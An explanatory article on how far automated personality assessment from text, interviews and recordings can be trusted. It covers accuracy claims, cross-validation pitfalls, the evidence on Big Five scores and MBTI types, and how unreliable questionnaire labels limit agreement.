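# How far to trust automated personality assessment from social media, interviews and recordings

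## What these systems do and what their labels stand for

Automated personality assessment uses software to estimate someone's personality from records of what they have written, said or done, such as social media posts, essays, job interviews and short videos. Researchers call the wider field personality computing. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025), a survey, dates the field's start to 2005, when the first program that classified personality from text appeared, and lists recruitment, marketing and health care among its uses. Much of the software's appeal is that it doesn't need a questionnaire, the older method. INSEAD Knowledge, a publication of the business school INSEAD, describes products in which a language model analyses a recording or a text and returns a profile. It argues that this is faster than a questionnaire and could be more accurate, because it captures natural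 behaviour.

Buyers usually first see a single accuracy figure for such a system. Suen, Hung and Lin (2019), in *TensorFlow-Based Automatic Personality Recognition Used in Asynchronous Video Interviews*, trained a program on recorded interviews of 120 job applicants and reported that it recognises five personality traits "at an accuracy between 90.9% and 97.4%". An IEEE Computer Society article reports "upwards of 89.7 percent" for another job interview system. The figures look similar but measure agreement with different things. The first system used the applicants' own questionnaire answers, while the second learned from ratings by online crowd workers who had watched people on video.

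To judge either figure, a reader needs to know both what the program's scores were compared with and how the developers measured the agreement, since "accuracy" in this field can mean the share of people sorted into the right class or one minus the average error. The buyer's purpose also matters. A recruiter who only ranks candidates needs the order to be right, a coach who tells a client that she is unusually anxious needs that client's score to be right, and an employer who wants good workers needs evidence about job performance. Suen and colleagues suggest that their program could replace questionnaires, which applicants may distort to look good. But they trained it on questionnaire answers, so any distortion in those answers also went into the training.

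### How developers build a system

*Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory* (Bleidorn and Hopwood, 2019) describes the usual procedure as collection, extraction and prediction. Developers first gather material from many people and attach a label to each person, which is the recorded score or category that the program should reproduce. They then turn the material into numbers. For text, this often means a large table with a row for each person, a column for each word or phrase, and a count in each cell. Most people never use most phrases, so most cells hold a zero and developers compress the table. For recordings, the numbers describe faces, voices, posture and words. *Pose as a Modality* (2025) combines all of these for 287 people filmed in interviews. Finally, developers fit a model, a formula whose weights they adjust until its output matches the labels as closely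 as possible.

In one of the larger studies that Bleidorn and Hopwood discuss, Park and colleagues used the status messages and questionnaire scores of 66,732 Facebook users. They extracted more than 50,000 words, phrases and topics from the messages, discarded those with almost no relation to the scores, and built their models on the remaining 5,106.

A model with thousands of adjustable weights can fit the people it was built on by memorising their quirks, which is called overfitting. The remedy is to test it on people held back from the fitting. In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the sample into, for example, ten equal parts, fit the model on nine and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has served once as the test, then average the results. Every choice that uses the labels must be made afresh in each round, without the test part. Stachl, Pargent and colleagues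 (2020) show the effect of breaking this rule in *Personality Research and Assessment in the Era of Machine Learning*. From 1,821 measures of smartphone use, they picked the ten that correlated best with extraversion in the whole sample, then fitted and tested a model on that same sample. It appeared to explain 16% of the variation in extraversion. When they repeated both the picking and the fitting without the held-back people, the figure fell to 4%.

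Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 papers and found that only about a fifth explicitly reported using separate data to fit, tune and test the model. Even when the data are kept separate, the people held back for testing come from the same platform and years as the rest of the sample. Bleidorn and Hopwood point out that a model's success with them does not show that it will work in a new population.

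Developers who use a large language model can skip the fitting and prompt the model for a score, but they still need labels to check the score against.

### Traits, types and the people who supply the labels

A trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels and acts. Nobody can observe a trait directly, so every label is a substitute for one. A label's meaning depends on the personality scheme it comes from and on who judged the person.

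Psychologists mostly use the Big Five. The scheme grew out of statistical analyses of the thousands of words that languages have for describing people, which showed that the descriptions cluster along five dimensions:

- openness: intellectual and insightful, as against unimaginative
- conscientiousness: organised and self-disciplined, as against careless
- extraversion: sociable and assertive, as against reserved
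- agreeableness: friendly and cooperative, as against antagonistic
- neuroticism: anxious and insecure, as against calm (many authors reverse this one and call it emotional stability)

Each is a continuous scale. A questionnaire asks how far someone agrees with statements such as "I am reserved" and adds up the answers.

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, or MBTI, sorts people into categories instead. It draws on Carl Jung's theory of types and assigns each person one side of each of four pairs: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, judging or perceiving. The combinations give sixteen types, each with a four-letter code such as INTJ. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* gives practical reasons for the MBTI's popularity among computer scientists: plenty of data is already labelled with MBTI types (many people post theirs online), and classification programs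 work naturally with categories.

With either scheme, the label may be a self-report (the person's own answers) or an observer rating (somebody else's judgement). The two differ widely when the observer is a stranger. Novikov and colleagues, summarising earlier research, note that people who know someone well tend to agree with that person's self-report, while strangers agree with it much less but still agree with one another.

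Researchers usually express agreement between two sets of scores as a correlation, written r. It runs from -1 through 0, where there is no linear relation, to 1, where the scores rise and fall together in an exact linear relation. Suppose five people have questionnaire scores for extraversion of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a program gives the same five people 40, 10, 20, 30 and 50. The correlation is 0.4. The program correctly identifies the most extraverted person but ranks the least extraverted second from the top. If it added 15 points to everybody's score, the correlation would still be 0.4, because a constant error does not affect r. Real systems tend to do slightly worse than this invented one. A meta-analysis cited in *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* found an average correlation of 0.30 between computer predictions and self-reports.

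### Questionnaire scores, impressions and behaviour

People use the phrase "predicting personality" for three tasks. The most common, which researchers call personality recognition, is to reproduce a person's questionnaire score. Suen and colleagues tried this with their applicants, and Park and colleagues with their Facebook users. A program that succeeds can guess roughly how someone would describe themselves.

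Personality perception, by contrast, means predicting the impression a person makes on others. When the others are strangers, researchers call this impression apparent personality. *OpenAHBU* (2026), an open-source toolkit for analysing faces on video, trains its personality function on such ratings, which it describes as observers' first impressions, not self-reported traits. Novikov and colleagues found that programs tend to predict observers' ratings better than questionnaire scores, most clearly where researchers tried both on the same data. This is probably because the program and the raters work from the same material, whereas someone filling in a questionnaire draws on a lifetime of memories that aren't in the clip. A high score for apparent personality therefore doesn't show that the program has judged the person's actual traits more accurately. The same footage can be used for both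 tasks. *Pose as a Modality* labels its interviews with self-reports, and the team plans to collect observer ratings too and compare the predictions.

An employer is more likely to want to know what the person will do. To build a program that predicts this, developers need records of what people did, such as sales, resignations or supervisors' appraisals. Few of the systems described here were built with such records. A vendor who offers a questionnaire-trained score as a forecast of job performance relies on the score's correlation with the questionnaire and the questionnaire's correlation with performance. Suppose, for illustration, that the first is 0.4 and the second 0.2. If the program's score is related to performance only through what it shares with the questionnaire, its correlation with performance is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. The program might also pick up something else in the recording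 that matters at work, which could raise or lower that correlation, but researchers would have to follow people into the job to find out.

### Essays and myPersonality

Two collections of text have shaped this research more than any others, and both use self-reports as labels. The older one, called Essays, holds about 2,500 stream-of-consciousness pieces by students who also completed a Big Five questionnaire. Researchers credit it to a 1999 paper by the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King, and they still use it. *HyperPersona* (2026) treats it as a benchmark, with each trait reduced to yes or no. *LEX-EC* (2026), a study of how language models classify personality, reports an average essay length of 672 words.

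Novikov and colleagues noticed that the 1999 paper describes essays collected between 1992 and 1998, while the data in circulation appear to date from 1997 to 2004. They suspect that the file extends a dataset from a different paper. Both papers mention at least two essays per student, so a model could be tested on students whose other essays it was trained on, which could inflate its score. *BIG5-TPoT* (2025) raises a separate doubt about a newer collection of 5,810 student essays that Pennebaker and colleagues gathered between 2015 and 2023. The students answered a 60-item questionnaire, but three quarters of the essays have fewer than 55 sentences, and many of those sentences may be unrelated to any of the items. For example, a student who writes about an exam for twenty minutes may reveal nothing about how trusting or tidy they are.

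The other collection came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that David Stillwell created in 2007, while a student, and later ran with Michal Kosinski. Users took psychological tests, saw their results, and could donate their profile data to research. On the *myPersonality Project website* (2015, updated 2018), Stillwell and Kosinski report that six million people had taken the tests by the time they closed the app in 2012, and that about 40% of them donated data. Bleidorn and Hopwood report nearly 7.5 million and about 30%. Both pairs of figures imply that somewhat over two million people shared their profiles, a far larger sample than psychologists working with student volunteers had ever had.

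Other academics could apply to use the data until April 2018, when Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing it. They said that maintaining the data, vetting projects and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people. That month they also learned that a professor with access had left login details in a public file online. Facebook was then reviewing outside apps after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had allegedly misused users' data. *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues* (Fleishman, 2018) reports that Facebook suspended myPersonality in April and banned it in August, saying that its creators had refused an audit and had protected the data poorly. Stillwell replied that users had given every necessary consent and that Facebook could not name a term the app had broken.

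Outside researchers can therefore no longer obtain the full data to recheck the best-known results in the field. They still have a sample of 250 users released by the organisers of a 2013 workshop. Novikov and colleagues found this sample in almost 30 of the papers they reviewed, more than any other dataset. *LEX-EC* uses single status updates from it, averaging 17 words. A test on 250 people is also imprecise. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.30 in a sample that size is compatible with a true value from about 0.18 to 0.41.

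### Examining a trained model as a personality test

Bleidorn and Hopwood propose that researchers treat a trained model as a new personality test and examine it as psychologists would any other. Their precedent is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a psychiatric questionnaire from 1943, whose makers chose items only because they separated patients with different diagnoses. It predicted well, but some items had no evident connection with what they were supposed to measure, the scales shared items, and the diagnoses they were based on were doubtful. Psychologists spent decades correcting these problems. Developers now choose digital features in much the same way, with some similarly odd results. In one early study of 167 Facebook users, neuroticism correlated at 0.18 with the length of the user's surname, probably by chance.

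Four of the properties in their framework come up constantly in judging these systems. *Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same person the same score across occasions, items or raters. Park and colleagues estimated it by dividing each user's posts into six-month blocks and comparing the scores. Reliability comes first because an erratic score cannot agree closely with anything else.

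*Convergent validity* is agreement between a measure and other measures of the same trait. For Park's models, correlations with self-reports ranged from 0.35 for neuroticism to 0.43 for openness. Stachl and colleagues caution that a model's agreement with the questionnaire it was trained to predict is weaker evidence than its agreement with a measure not used in training. For comparison, Novikov and colleagues report that two different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9 on the same trait. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), correlations between scores from a chatbot conversation and questionnaire scores ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

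A measure has *discriminant validity* if it does not agree strongly with measures of different traits. A program that marks every cheerful writer as extraverted, agreeable and conscientious has measured one thing and reported it as three traits. Park's models had this problem to some extent, with an average correlation between different traits of 0.29, compared with 0.19 in the questionnaires. The problem was clearer in the chatbot study, where the conscientiousness scores grouped with extraversion rather than with the questionnaire's measure of conscientiousness.

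*Criterion validity* is how well a measure predicts an outcome outside the test, such as job performance. Stachl and colleagues would let it outweigh the other kinds of validity when developers train a program directly on an outcome, such as job fit, and nobody reads the output as a trait. They see little reason to hold such a program to the standards of a questionnaire. Those standards still apply to a program that returns a score for conscientiousness, but there is little evidence that most of these programs meet them. Nearly all the studies that Novikov and colleagues reviewed reported only convergent validity.

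## Whether Big Five scores and MBTI types predict behaviour

A program that reproduced questionnaire scores without error would predict behaviour as well as the questionnaire does. A buyer can therefore check how well the scores or types predict behaviour before checking how accurately a program reproduces them. Psychologists have studied the Big Five for decades and have mostly found real but weak links between scores and behaviour. There is much less evidence that MBTI types predict behaviour, and sorting people into types discards some of what the questionnaire measured.

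### Big Five scores and life outcomes

In 2006 Daniel Ozer and Verónica Benet-Martínez reviewed the published links between the Big Five and life outcomes. Extraversion, for example, was associated with social status and well-being, conscientiousness with health and success at work, and neuroticism with mental illness. Over the following decade, other teams failed to replicate many well-known findings in psychology, and nobody knew how many of the Big Five links would replicate.

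In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Soto (2019) retested 78 published links between personality traits and life outcomes. He registered his hypotheses and analyses in advance, so he could not choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data. A typical test had about 1,500 participants. In 87% of the tests, the link was statistically significant and in the expected direction. The links were typically 77% as strong as in the original studies, so a published correlation of 0.26 would shrink to 0.20.

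These results come from online surveys in which more than 6,100 adults described both their personality and their lives. Some of the original studies had instead followed people over time or interviewed them in person, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes*. The links Soto found tended to be stronger where the original study had relied on self-reported outcomes. Some of the link between traits and outcomes may therefore come from how people describe themselves, since a person who likes to present herself well can claim to be both organised and successful. Because everyone answered at a single point in time, the surveys also cannot establish that the trait came before the outcome.

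The links generally hold across different groups of people. *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?* (Soto, 2021) reanalysed the same data, pairing each of the five traits with 83 outcomes. Of the 415 pairs, 293 had a correlation of at least 0.10 among men, women or both. Only 33 of those correlations differed meaningfully between the sexes, and none was positive for one sex and negative for the other. Most links also held across age and ethnic groups.

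Many of these links between traits and outcomes weakened, however, when Soto held the other four traits constant. The five traits overlap. Agreeable people, for example, tend to be somewhat more conscientious and less neurotic than average, so several traits can carry the same information about an outcome. Drawing a separate conclusion from each of the five scores in a personality profile may therefore count some of the evidence more than once.

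### Job performance

The most useful current figures for employers come from Sackett, Zhang and colleagues' *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). They use averages from many earlier studies to compare how well common hiring methods predict overall job performance. They distinguish general Big Five questionnaires from "contextualized" ones, whose questions are about behaviour at work.

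| Trait | Correlation with job performance, general questionnaire | Correlation with job performance, questionnaire about work |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Openness | 0.06 | 0.12 |

If conscientiousness and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.21 means that about 57 of every 100 people in the more conscientious half will also be in the better-performing half, rather than the 50 expected by chance. In the same comparison, structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, reach 0.42, or about 64 in 100, and tests of job knowledge reach 0.40. Sackett and colleagues observe that methods specific to a job tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits or abilities.

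The figures in the table are estimates that depend on how researchers correct the raw correlations. One correction is for random error in the measure of performance. Two supervisors often rate the same worker differently, and this error lowers any correlation with their ratings. The other correction is for range restriction. If a company hires only people who score high on a test, its staff differ little on that test, and the correlation between their scores and their performance will be lower than it would be among all applicants.

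Earlier researchers estimated range restriction from studies of job applicants, then used that estimate to correct the results of every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, and employers had almost never used the test in question to hire them. Range restriction in such studies is usually small, so the correction exaggerated how well the tests predicted performance. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimate for conscientiousness was 0.31. Dropping the correction where it had no sound basis, and adding newer data for some of the methods, lowered the estimate to 0.21. Critics object that most of the new estimates are effectively uncorrected for range restriction. If the critics are right, the true values are somewhat higher.

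Zell and Lesick (2022), in *Big five personality traits and performance*, found similar results when they combined 54 meta-analyses covering more than 550,000 people. Job performance correlated at 0.20 with conscientiousness, -0.15 with neuroticism and 0.14 with extraversion. Conscientiousness correlated more strongly with academic performance, at 0.28. *Revisiting the Big Five–academic performance association* (2026) puts this last association at 0.20 in a model that includes all five traits at once, which fits Soto's finding that the traits share some of their predictive power.

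These are averages, and individual workplaces vary. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation for general conscientiousness falls below 0.02 in about one setting in ten. The correlations also depend on what "performance" means. Pletzer and Abrahams (2025), in *Personality and job performance*, report that traits best explain counterproductive behaviour, such as stealing or skipping work, followed by voluntary helpfulness and then how well people do the core tasks of the job.

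How well a personality test predicts also depends on what is at stake for the person taking it. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, compared studies in which people had little to gain from a good score, such as assessments of current employees, with studies of job applicants. The tests predicted consistently better in the low-stakes studies. Since most of the research behind the usual averages tested current employees, those averages may overstate how well a test will predict when an employer gives it to applicants.

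A weak predictor can still be useful alongside others. Sackett and colleagues looked at every combination of five hiring methods, including a conscientiousness questionnaire, and found an average correlation with performance of 0.47. That average does not isolate what conscientiousness contributes, but it is a fairer guide than the correlation for a trait score alone, because a careful employer would combine the score with other methods.

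None of this research establishes that a trait causes good work. PsyPost's *Synthesis of over 50 meta-analyses examines link between Big Five personality* quotes Zell and Lesick acknowledging that success might change people's personalities, or that something else, such as a comfortable upbringing, might affect both. A recruiter who only wants a forecast can accept that uncertainty, but a coach who tells a client that becoming more organised will raise her sales is assuming that the trait causes the result.

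### Single acts and averages

Psychologists have argued for more than half a century about whether correlations of this size make traits worth measuring. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence and found that questionnaire scores for traits seldom correlated with behaviour above about 0.30, a typical value he called the "personality coefficient". He also drew on experiments from the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated in one situation was only slightly more likely than others to cheat in a different one. Mischel concluded that behaviour depends on the situation far more than trait theories had assumed.

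Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been wrong to try to predict single acts. One act is a poor measure of how someone generally behaves, much as one exam question is a poor measure of mathematical ability. Epstein had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day's record was a poor predictor of another's, but averages over about two weeks agreed closely with each other.

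Some arithmetic explains why. Suppose that a trait correlates at 0.20 with any single act, and that any two acts correlate at 0.16 with each other. Put every act on a scale with a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of how widely people differ), and put the trait on the same kind of scale. Now add up 14 acts:

- The covariance of the trait with the total, meaning how far the two vary together, is 14 × 0.20 = 2.8.
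- The variance of the total is 14 for the acts themselves, plus 14 × 13 × 0.16 = 29.12 for the overlap between them. That makes 43.12.
- The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the variance: 2.8 ÷ 6.57 = 0.43.

Dividing the total by 14 to get an average leaves the correlation unchanged. The trait thus predicts the average about twice as well as it predicts any one act. Accidental influences, such as a headache or a late bus, differ from one act to the next and largely cancel out, while the trait affects each act in the same direction. The correlation keeps rising as more acts are included, but it can never exceed 0.20 ÷ √0.16, or 0.50, because the acts also have things in common that the trait does not capture.

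Epstein's argument supports using traits to describe how people behave on the whole, but it doesn't improve the prediction of a single act, where the correlation remains at the 0.20 Mischel found. For example, a candidate's average behaviour over 14 meetings doesn't help predict whether she will lose her temper at Tuesday's meeting.

Vendors also can't use this argument to justify higher figures for job performance. A supervisor's annual rating already sums up months of behaviour, so the 0.21 figure already includes much of the benefit of averaging.

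Mischel did not think averaging had settled the matter. In 1982, he and Philip Peake argued that repeated observations in one kind of situation show only that people are stable over time. A student who always arrives at lectures on time may still hand in untidy notes. Averaging observations across lectures improves the forecast of punctuality at lectures, but it does not establish a general trait of conscientiousness.

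Most psychologists now think that traits and situations jointly shape behaviour, and that personality affects behaviour more in some situations than in others. In *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, Judge and Zapata sorted jobs by how tightly they constrain behaviour and which traits they call on. All five traits predicted performance better in jobs that gave people more discretion. If every step of a job follows a script, an organised person and a careless one will do much the same thing. Pletzer and Abrahams likewise conclude that taking the situation into account can improve predictions from personality. A program that gives a candidate the same "job fit" score for every post does not account for these differences between jobs.

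### What a type throws away

The MBTI questionnaire also yields a continuous score on each of its four pairs, but the four-letter code records only which side of a cutoff each score falls on. On a scale from 0 to 100 with the cutoff at 50, someone who scores 49 would be labelled an introvert and someone who scores 51 an extravert, although they gave nearly identical answers. The person who scores 51 would get the same letter as someone who scores 95.

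Splitting a score into two types reduces its predictive power. If the scores follow a bell curve and the cut falls in the middle, any correlation with an outcome shrinks to about 80% of its size, so 0.20 becomes 0.16. For a researcher trying to detect the link, that is roughly as bad as discarding a third of the participants. The loss is larger when the cut is off-centre. If 80% of people fall on one side, the 0.20 drops to 0.14.

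Cutting each scale in two also makes the results unstable. In a 1983 study that critics of the MBTI often cite, Nancy McCarley and Thomas Carskadon gave people the questionnaire twice, five weeks apart, and half of them changed at least one letter. This can happen even when the underlying scores are steady. A correlation of 0.90 between the two occasions would be excellent for a personality questionnaire. If every scale achieved that, and scores followed a bell curve cut in the middle, about 86% of people would stay on the same side of the cut on any one scale. If the four scales were also independent, the share who kept all four letters would be that figure to the fourth power, or about 54%.

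The MBTI scales' reliabilities fall short of 0.90. Ken Randall, Mary Isaacson and Carrie Ciro published a systematic review of the MBTI's validity and reliability in 2017. Of the 221 studies they considered, only seven met their criteria, and three of those had tested people twice. Combining those three, they estimated reliabilities of 0.75 or higher for three of the scales and 0.61 for thinking and feeling. They urged caution because the studies differed widely and mostly involved college students. If the reliabilities were exactly 0.75 and 0.61, by the same calculation only about a third of people would get the same four-letter code both times. A label that changes this easily limits how accurately any program can predict it, and the same is true to a lesser degree of every self-report.

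MBTI scores on each scale mostly form a single hump, with many people near the middle. If people came in two kinds, the scores would form two humps with few people in between, as the heights of a mixed group of adults and toddlers would, and the cuts between types would be easier to defend. Some researchers in the 1990s reported two humps, but Tammy Bess and Robert Harvey showed in 2002 that these came from how the scoring software approximated the distribution. The second hump disappeared when they used a finer approximation.

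### The MBTI and its critics

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who developed one of the main Big Five questionnaires, compared the two schemes in a 1989 study of 468 adults. They found no support for the idea that the MBTI identifies distinct types, but each of its four scales, scored continuously, correlated with a Big Five trait. The extraversion-introversion scale correlated with Big Five extraversion at around 0.7, and sensing-intuition correlated with openness about as strongly. Thinking-feeling correlated with agreeableness, and judging-perceiving with conscientiousness, at between 0.4 and 0.5.

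The MBTI has no counterpart to neuroticism, the trait with the clearest links to depression and other mental illness. Even a program that reproduced MBTI types perfectly would therefore reveal little about how anxious or easily upset a person is. This omission may explain some of the MBTI's popularity, since all sixteen type descriptions are flattering and none includes worrying too much.

Randall and colleagues viewed the MBTI more favourably than most of its critics do. Four of their seven studies examined whether the questionnaire measures what it is meant to, and they judged that these studies agreed its validity was reasonable. Their verdict is compatible with McCrae and Costa's, because the questionnaire can have four usable scales even if the sixteen types do not exist.

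In 2019 the psychologists Randy Stein and Alexander Swan argued that MBTI theory, which holds that each person has a "true type", conflicts with known facts, contradicts itself in places and is hard to test. One difficulty in testing it is that MBTI practitioners encourage clients who disagree with their result to settle on a "best-fit" type themselves. This may make for a better conversation, but it means that a wrong result never counts against the theory.

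The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the questionnaire, replies that the continuous scores are about as reliable as those of other personality questionnaires, and that people who change type usually change only one letter, on a scale where they scored close to the middle. Both points are fair, but they are what one would expect if the traits were continuous, so they support using the scores and weaken the case for sorting people into types.

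The company also says that the MBTI describes preferences, not abilities, that it is meant to help people understand themselves and work together, and that employers should not use it to choose staff. Its response to the complaint that types fail to predict performance is therefore that they aren't supposed to. A vendor who infers MBTI types from candidates' writing and offers them to recruiters cannot cite the publisher in support.

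The MBTI has little other support. In 1991 a committee of the US National Research Council found too little well-designed research to justify using it even in career counselling. William Gardner and Mark Martinko, who reviewed studies of managers in 1996, found few consistent links between type and effectiveness. Certain types are common in certain occupations, as supporters sometimes point out, but this is evidence about which jobs people choose or get. A type could be common among accountants without its members being better at accountancy than their colleagues.

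A rough calculation suggests that the MBTI's judging–perceiving categories would predict job performance only weakly. If the judging–perceiving scale correlates at 0.47 with conscientiousness, conscientiousness correlates at 0.21 with job performance, and the scale has no other connection with performance, the scale's correlation with performance is about 0.10. Splitting the scale into two categories lowers this to 0.08. An employer would need to track hundreds of workers to distinguish such a small correlation from chance.

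### A questionnaire generated from an astrology book

In a 2026 study in *iScience*, the Jerusalem scientists Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy tested, partly by accident, an argument often made by defenders of a personality scheme, that it must be right because it predicts something. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli scientists*, they had developed a way to use ChatGPT to generate a personality questionnaire from any English text.

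The researchers made one questionnaire from the DSM-5, the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, and another from an astrology textbook that assigns personality traits to zodiac signs. Columbia Gorge News describes the astrology questionnaire as a control, and gives "often suspects others' motives" as an example of a statement the model derived from the DSM-5's section on paranoid personality disorder. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that 600 people then answered both questionnaires and a standard Big Five inventory.

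According to TechRadar, the questionnaires predicted many life outcomes about equally well, although the astrology questionnaire did worse on mental health. Since even an astrology questionnaire can predict outcomes, prediction alone doesn't prove that the theory behind a questionnaire is right.

But the result doesn't support astrology. An astrology textbook might call people born under Aries impulsive, and a language model can turn that into a statement such as "I often act without thinking". Anyone who agrees with the statement is describing themselves as impulsive, whatever their birthday. The questionnaire collected ordinary self-descriptions, which are related to life outcomes regardless of which book inspired the wording. To test the astrological claim, researchers would have to check whether people born under Aries agree with the Aries statements more than other people do.

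The pattern of answers also counted against the theory. Astrologers group the twelve signs under four elements (fire, earth, air and water), so statements from signs of the same element should have grouped together. TechRadar reports that they instead formed broader groups resembling the personality dimensions psychologists already knew. The astrology questionnaire was also less internally consistent than the DSM-5 one on most of the traits it was meant to measure. The Big Five inventory came closest to its expected structure.

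Monsa and colleagues also tested the method by giving GPT-4, the language model used to write the questionnaires, a Bosch oven manual and a description of a landscape from *The Lord of the Rings*. It produced personality statements from these too, though they found that unrelated sources could yield weak or narrow ones. Evidently, it is easy to produce plausible questions from almost any text.

Before anyone in the study had answered, GPT-4 estimated the average response to each statement on a five-point scale. Its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the DSM-5 questionnaire and 0.85 for the astrology one. A model can achieve this by predicting that most people agree with "I care about my friends" and few agree with "I enjoy hurting others", without any information about how respondents differ from one another. The researchers caution that predicting average answers does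 not establish that a questionnaire measures individual differences.

The same reasoning applies to respectable schemes. A correlation of 0.21 between conscientiousness and job performance is a good reason to measure conscientiousness, but it does not prove that personality has exactly five dimensions. Pletzer and Abrahams report that HEXACO, a rival scheme with six traits, explains more of the variation in job performance than the Big Five. If an MBTI scale predicts how talkative people are in meetings, its overlap with extraversion is enough to explain the result. To support the types themselves, a study would have to show that people's four-letter types predict their behaviour better than the four continuous scores from the same answers.

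## How far a self-report can serve as the correct answer

The Big Five has enough evidence behind it to be worth measuring, but the label used as the correct answer is usually one person's answers to one questionnaire on one day, and these contain both random and systematic error. Random error raises a score on one occasion and lowers it on another, for example because of a bad night's sleep or a misread question. Systematic error moves a person's score in the same direction every time. A man who thinks he is a better listener than he is will probably give the same answer next month. Researchers can estimate how much random error lowers a program's agreement with the questionnaire. Systematic error is harder to detect, and a program can learn to reproduce it.

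### How random error limits agreement

To estimate random error, researchers give the same people the same questionnaire twice, usually a few weeks apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. This correlation is the questionnaire's retest reliability. Novikov and colleagues, citing a 2014 analysis by Timo Gnambs, give a range of 0.674 to 0.851 for the Big Five, depending on the trait and the questionnaire. An older meta-analysis, *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment*, combined 848 retest reliabilities and found averages from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.76 for extraversion.

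Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how unreliability lowers a correlation, an effect that psychologists call attenuation. Think of each score as a stable part plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from the stable part. Random errors in two measures have nothing to do with each other, so they add nothing to the covariance between the measures. They do make each set of scores more spread out, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. The covariance stays the same while the divisor grows, which gives:

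observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

The "true" correlation here is the one between the stable parts of the two sets of scores. Suppose it is 0.60, and the reliability is 0.80 for the program's scores and 0.70 for the questionnaire's. The observed correlation would be 0.60 × √(0.80 × 0.70), or about 0.45.

The same formula gives the highest correlation that any program could reach with a questionnaire. If a program had no random error and its scores matched the stable part of the questionnaire exactly, its reliability and its true correlation would both be 1. Its observed correlation would then be the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which is between 0.82 and 0.92 for the range of reliabilities from Gnambs. A developer who reports a correlation of 1 has probably made a mistake.

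### Whether noisy labels explain low scores

Developers often blame the labels when their programs agree only modestly with questionnaires. Readers can use the formula to check how much of the shortfall label error explains. Novikov and colleagues consider correlations of 0.42 to 0.48 the credible upper limits in the published research. If the observed correlation is 0.45, about the middle of that range, and the label reliability is 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.45/√0.70, or 0.54. Removing all the random error from the labels would therefore raise the correlation by 0.09 and leave it 0.46 short of 1. The program would then account for about 29% (0.54²) of the stable differences between people's questionnaire scores.

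Random error in the labels could explain the whole shortfall only if their reliability were 0.45 squared, or about 0.20. All questionnaires in common use have much higher retest reliability.

Measurement error in the self-report explains even less of a program's low accuracy when the questionnaire is long. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) had 416 people answer the same 100 statements twice, about 13 days apart. The interval was long enough for most people to forget their answers and too short for much real change. Retest reliabilities for the six HEXACO traits ranged from 0.86 to 0.92, so the scores of a program that measured a trait perfectly could correlate at least 0.93 with the self-reports. With a typical reliability of 0.88, correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.45 only to 0.48.

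Labels can also be out of date. Novikov and colleagues put the correlation between people's scores several years apart at about 0.6 or somewhat higher. Some of the drop from the retest figures reflects real change in people's personalities. If a developer pairs this year's posts with a questionnaire from five years ago, the program may correctly describe the person as they are now and still disagree with the label.

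### What a ten-item questionnaire costs

The label also depends on which questionnaire is used. Different Big Five questionnaires correlate at about 0.6 to 0.9, and random error does not fully explain the lower correlations. If two questionnaires each had a reliability of 0.75, correcting a correlation of 0.6 for random error would raise it only to 0.80, so they would be measuring slightly different things under the same name. Even 0.6 is well above what programs usually achieve, so a second questionnaire is a much better substitute for the first than a program is.

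Some datasets use very short questionnaires because participants have little patience. The best known is the BFI-10, which has two statements for each trait. *A Short Scale for Assessing the Big Five Dimensions of Personality* (Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues, 2013) reports that it takes about a minute. *Personality Traits and Further Training* lists its two statements for conscientiousness as "tends to be lazy" and "does a thorough job". Each statement has five possible answers, so only nine totals are possible, and neither statement covers punctuality or tidiness.

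Answers to the two statements for a trait often disagree. Psychologists measure this with internal consistency, which estimates reliability from how closely answers given in one sitting correlate. In *Big Five Personality Traits Predict Successful Transitions From School to Vocational Education*, it ranged from 0.35 for agreeableness to 0.55 for extraversion. A 2025 study of classmates, *Becoming as Open‐Minded and Organized as My Classmates?*, found similar values, from 0.33 to 0.62.

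These figures make the BFI-10 look worse than it is. Its makers chose statements that cover different parts of a trait, and a person can be both thorough and lazy. Internal consistency counts that difference as error, even though the person may give the same two answers every time. The school study reports that the BFI-10 has an average retest reliability of 0.75 and predicts many outcomes about as well as much longer questionnaires. Henry and colleagues found more evidence that retest reliability is the better guide. Among the HEXACO's 25 narrower scales, those with higher retest reliability tended to show closer agreement between people's self-reports and ratings by others who knew them (a rank correlation of 0.69). Internal consistency in the same sample had almost no relation to that agreement (-0.07).

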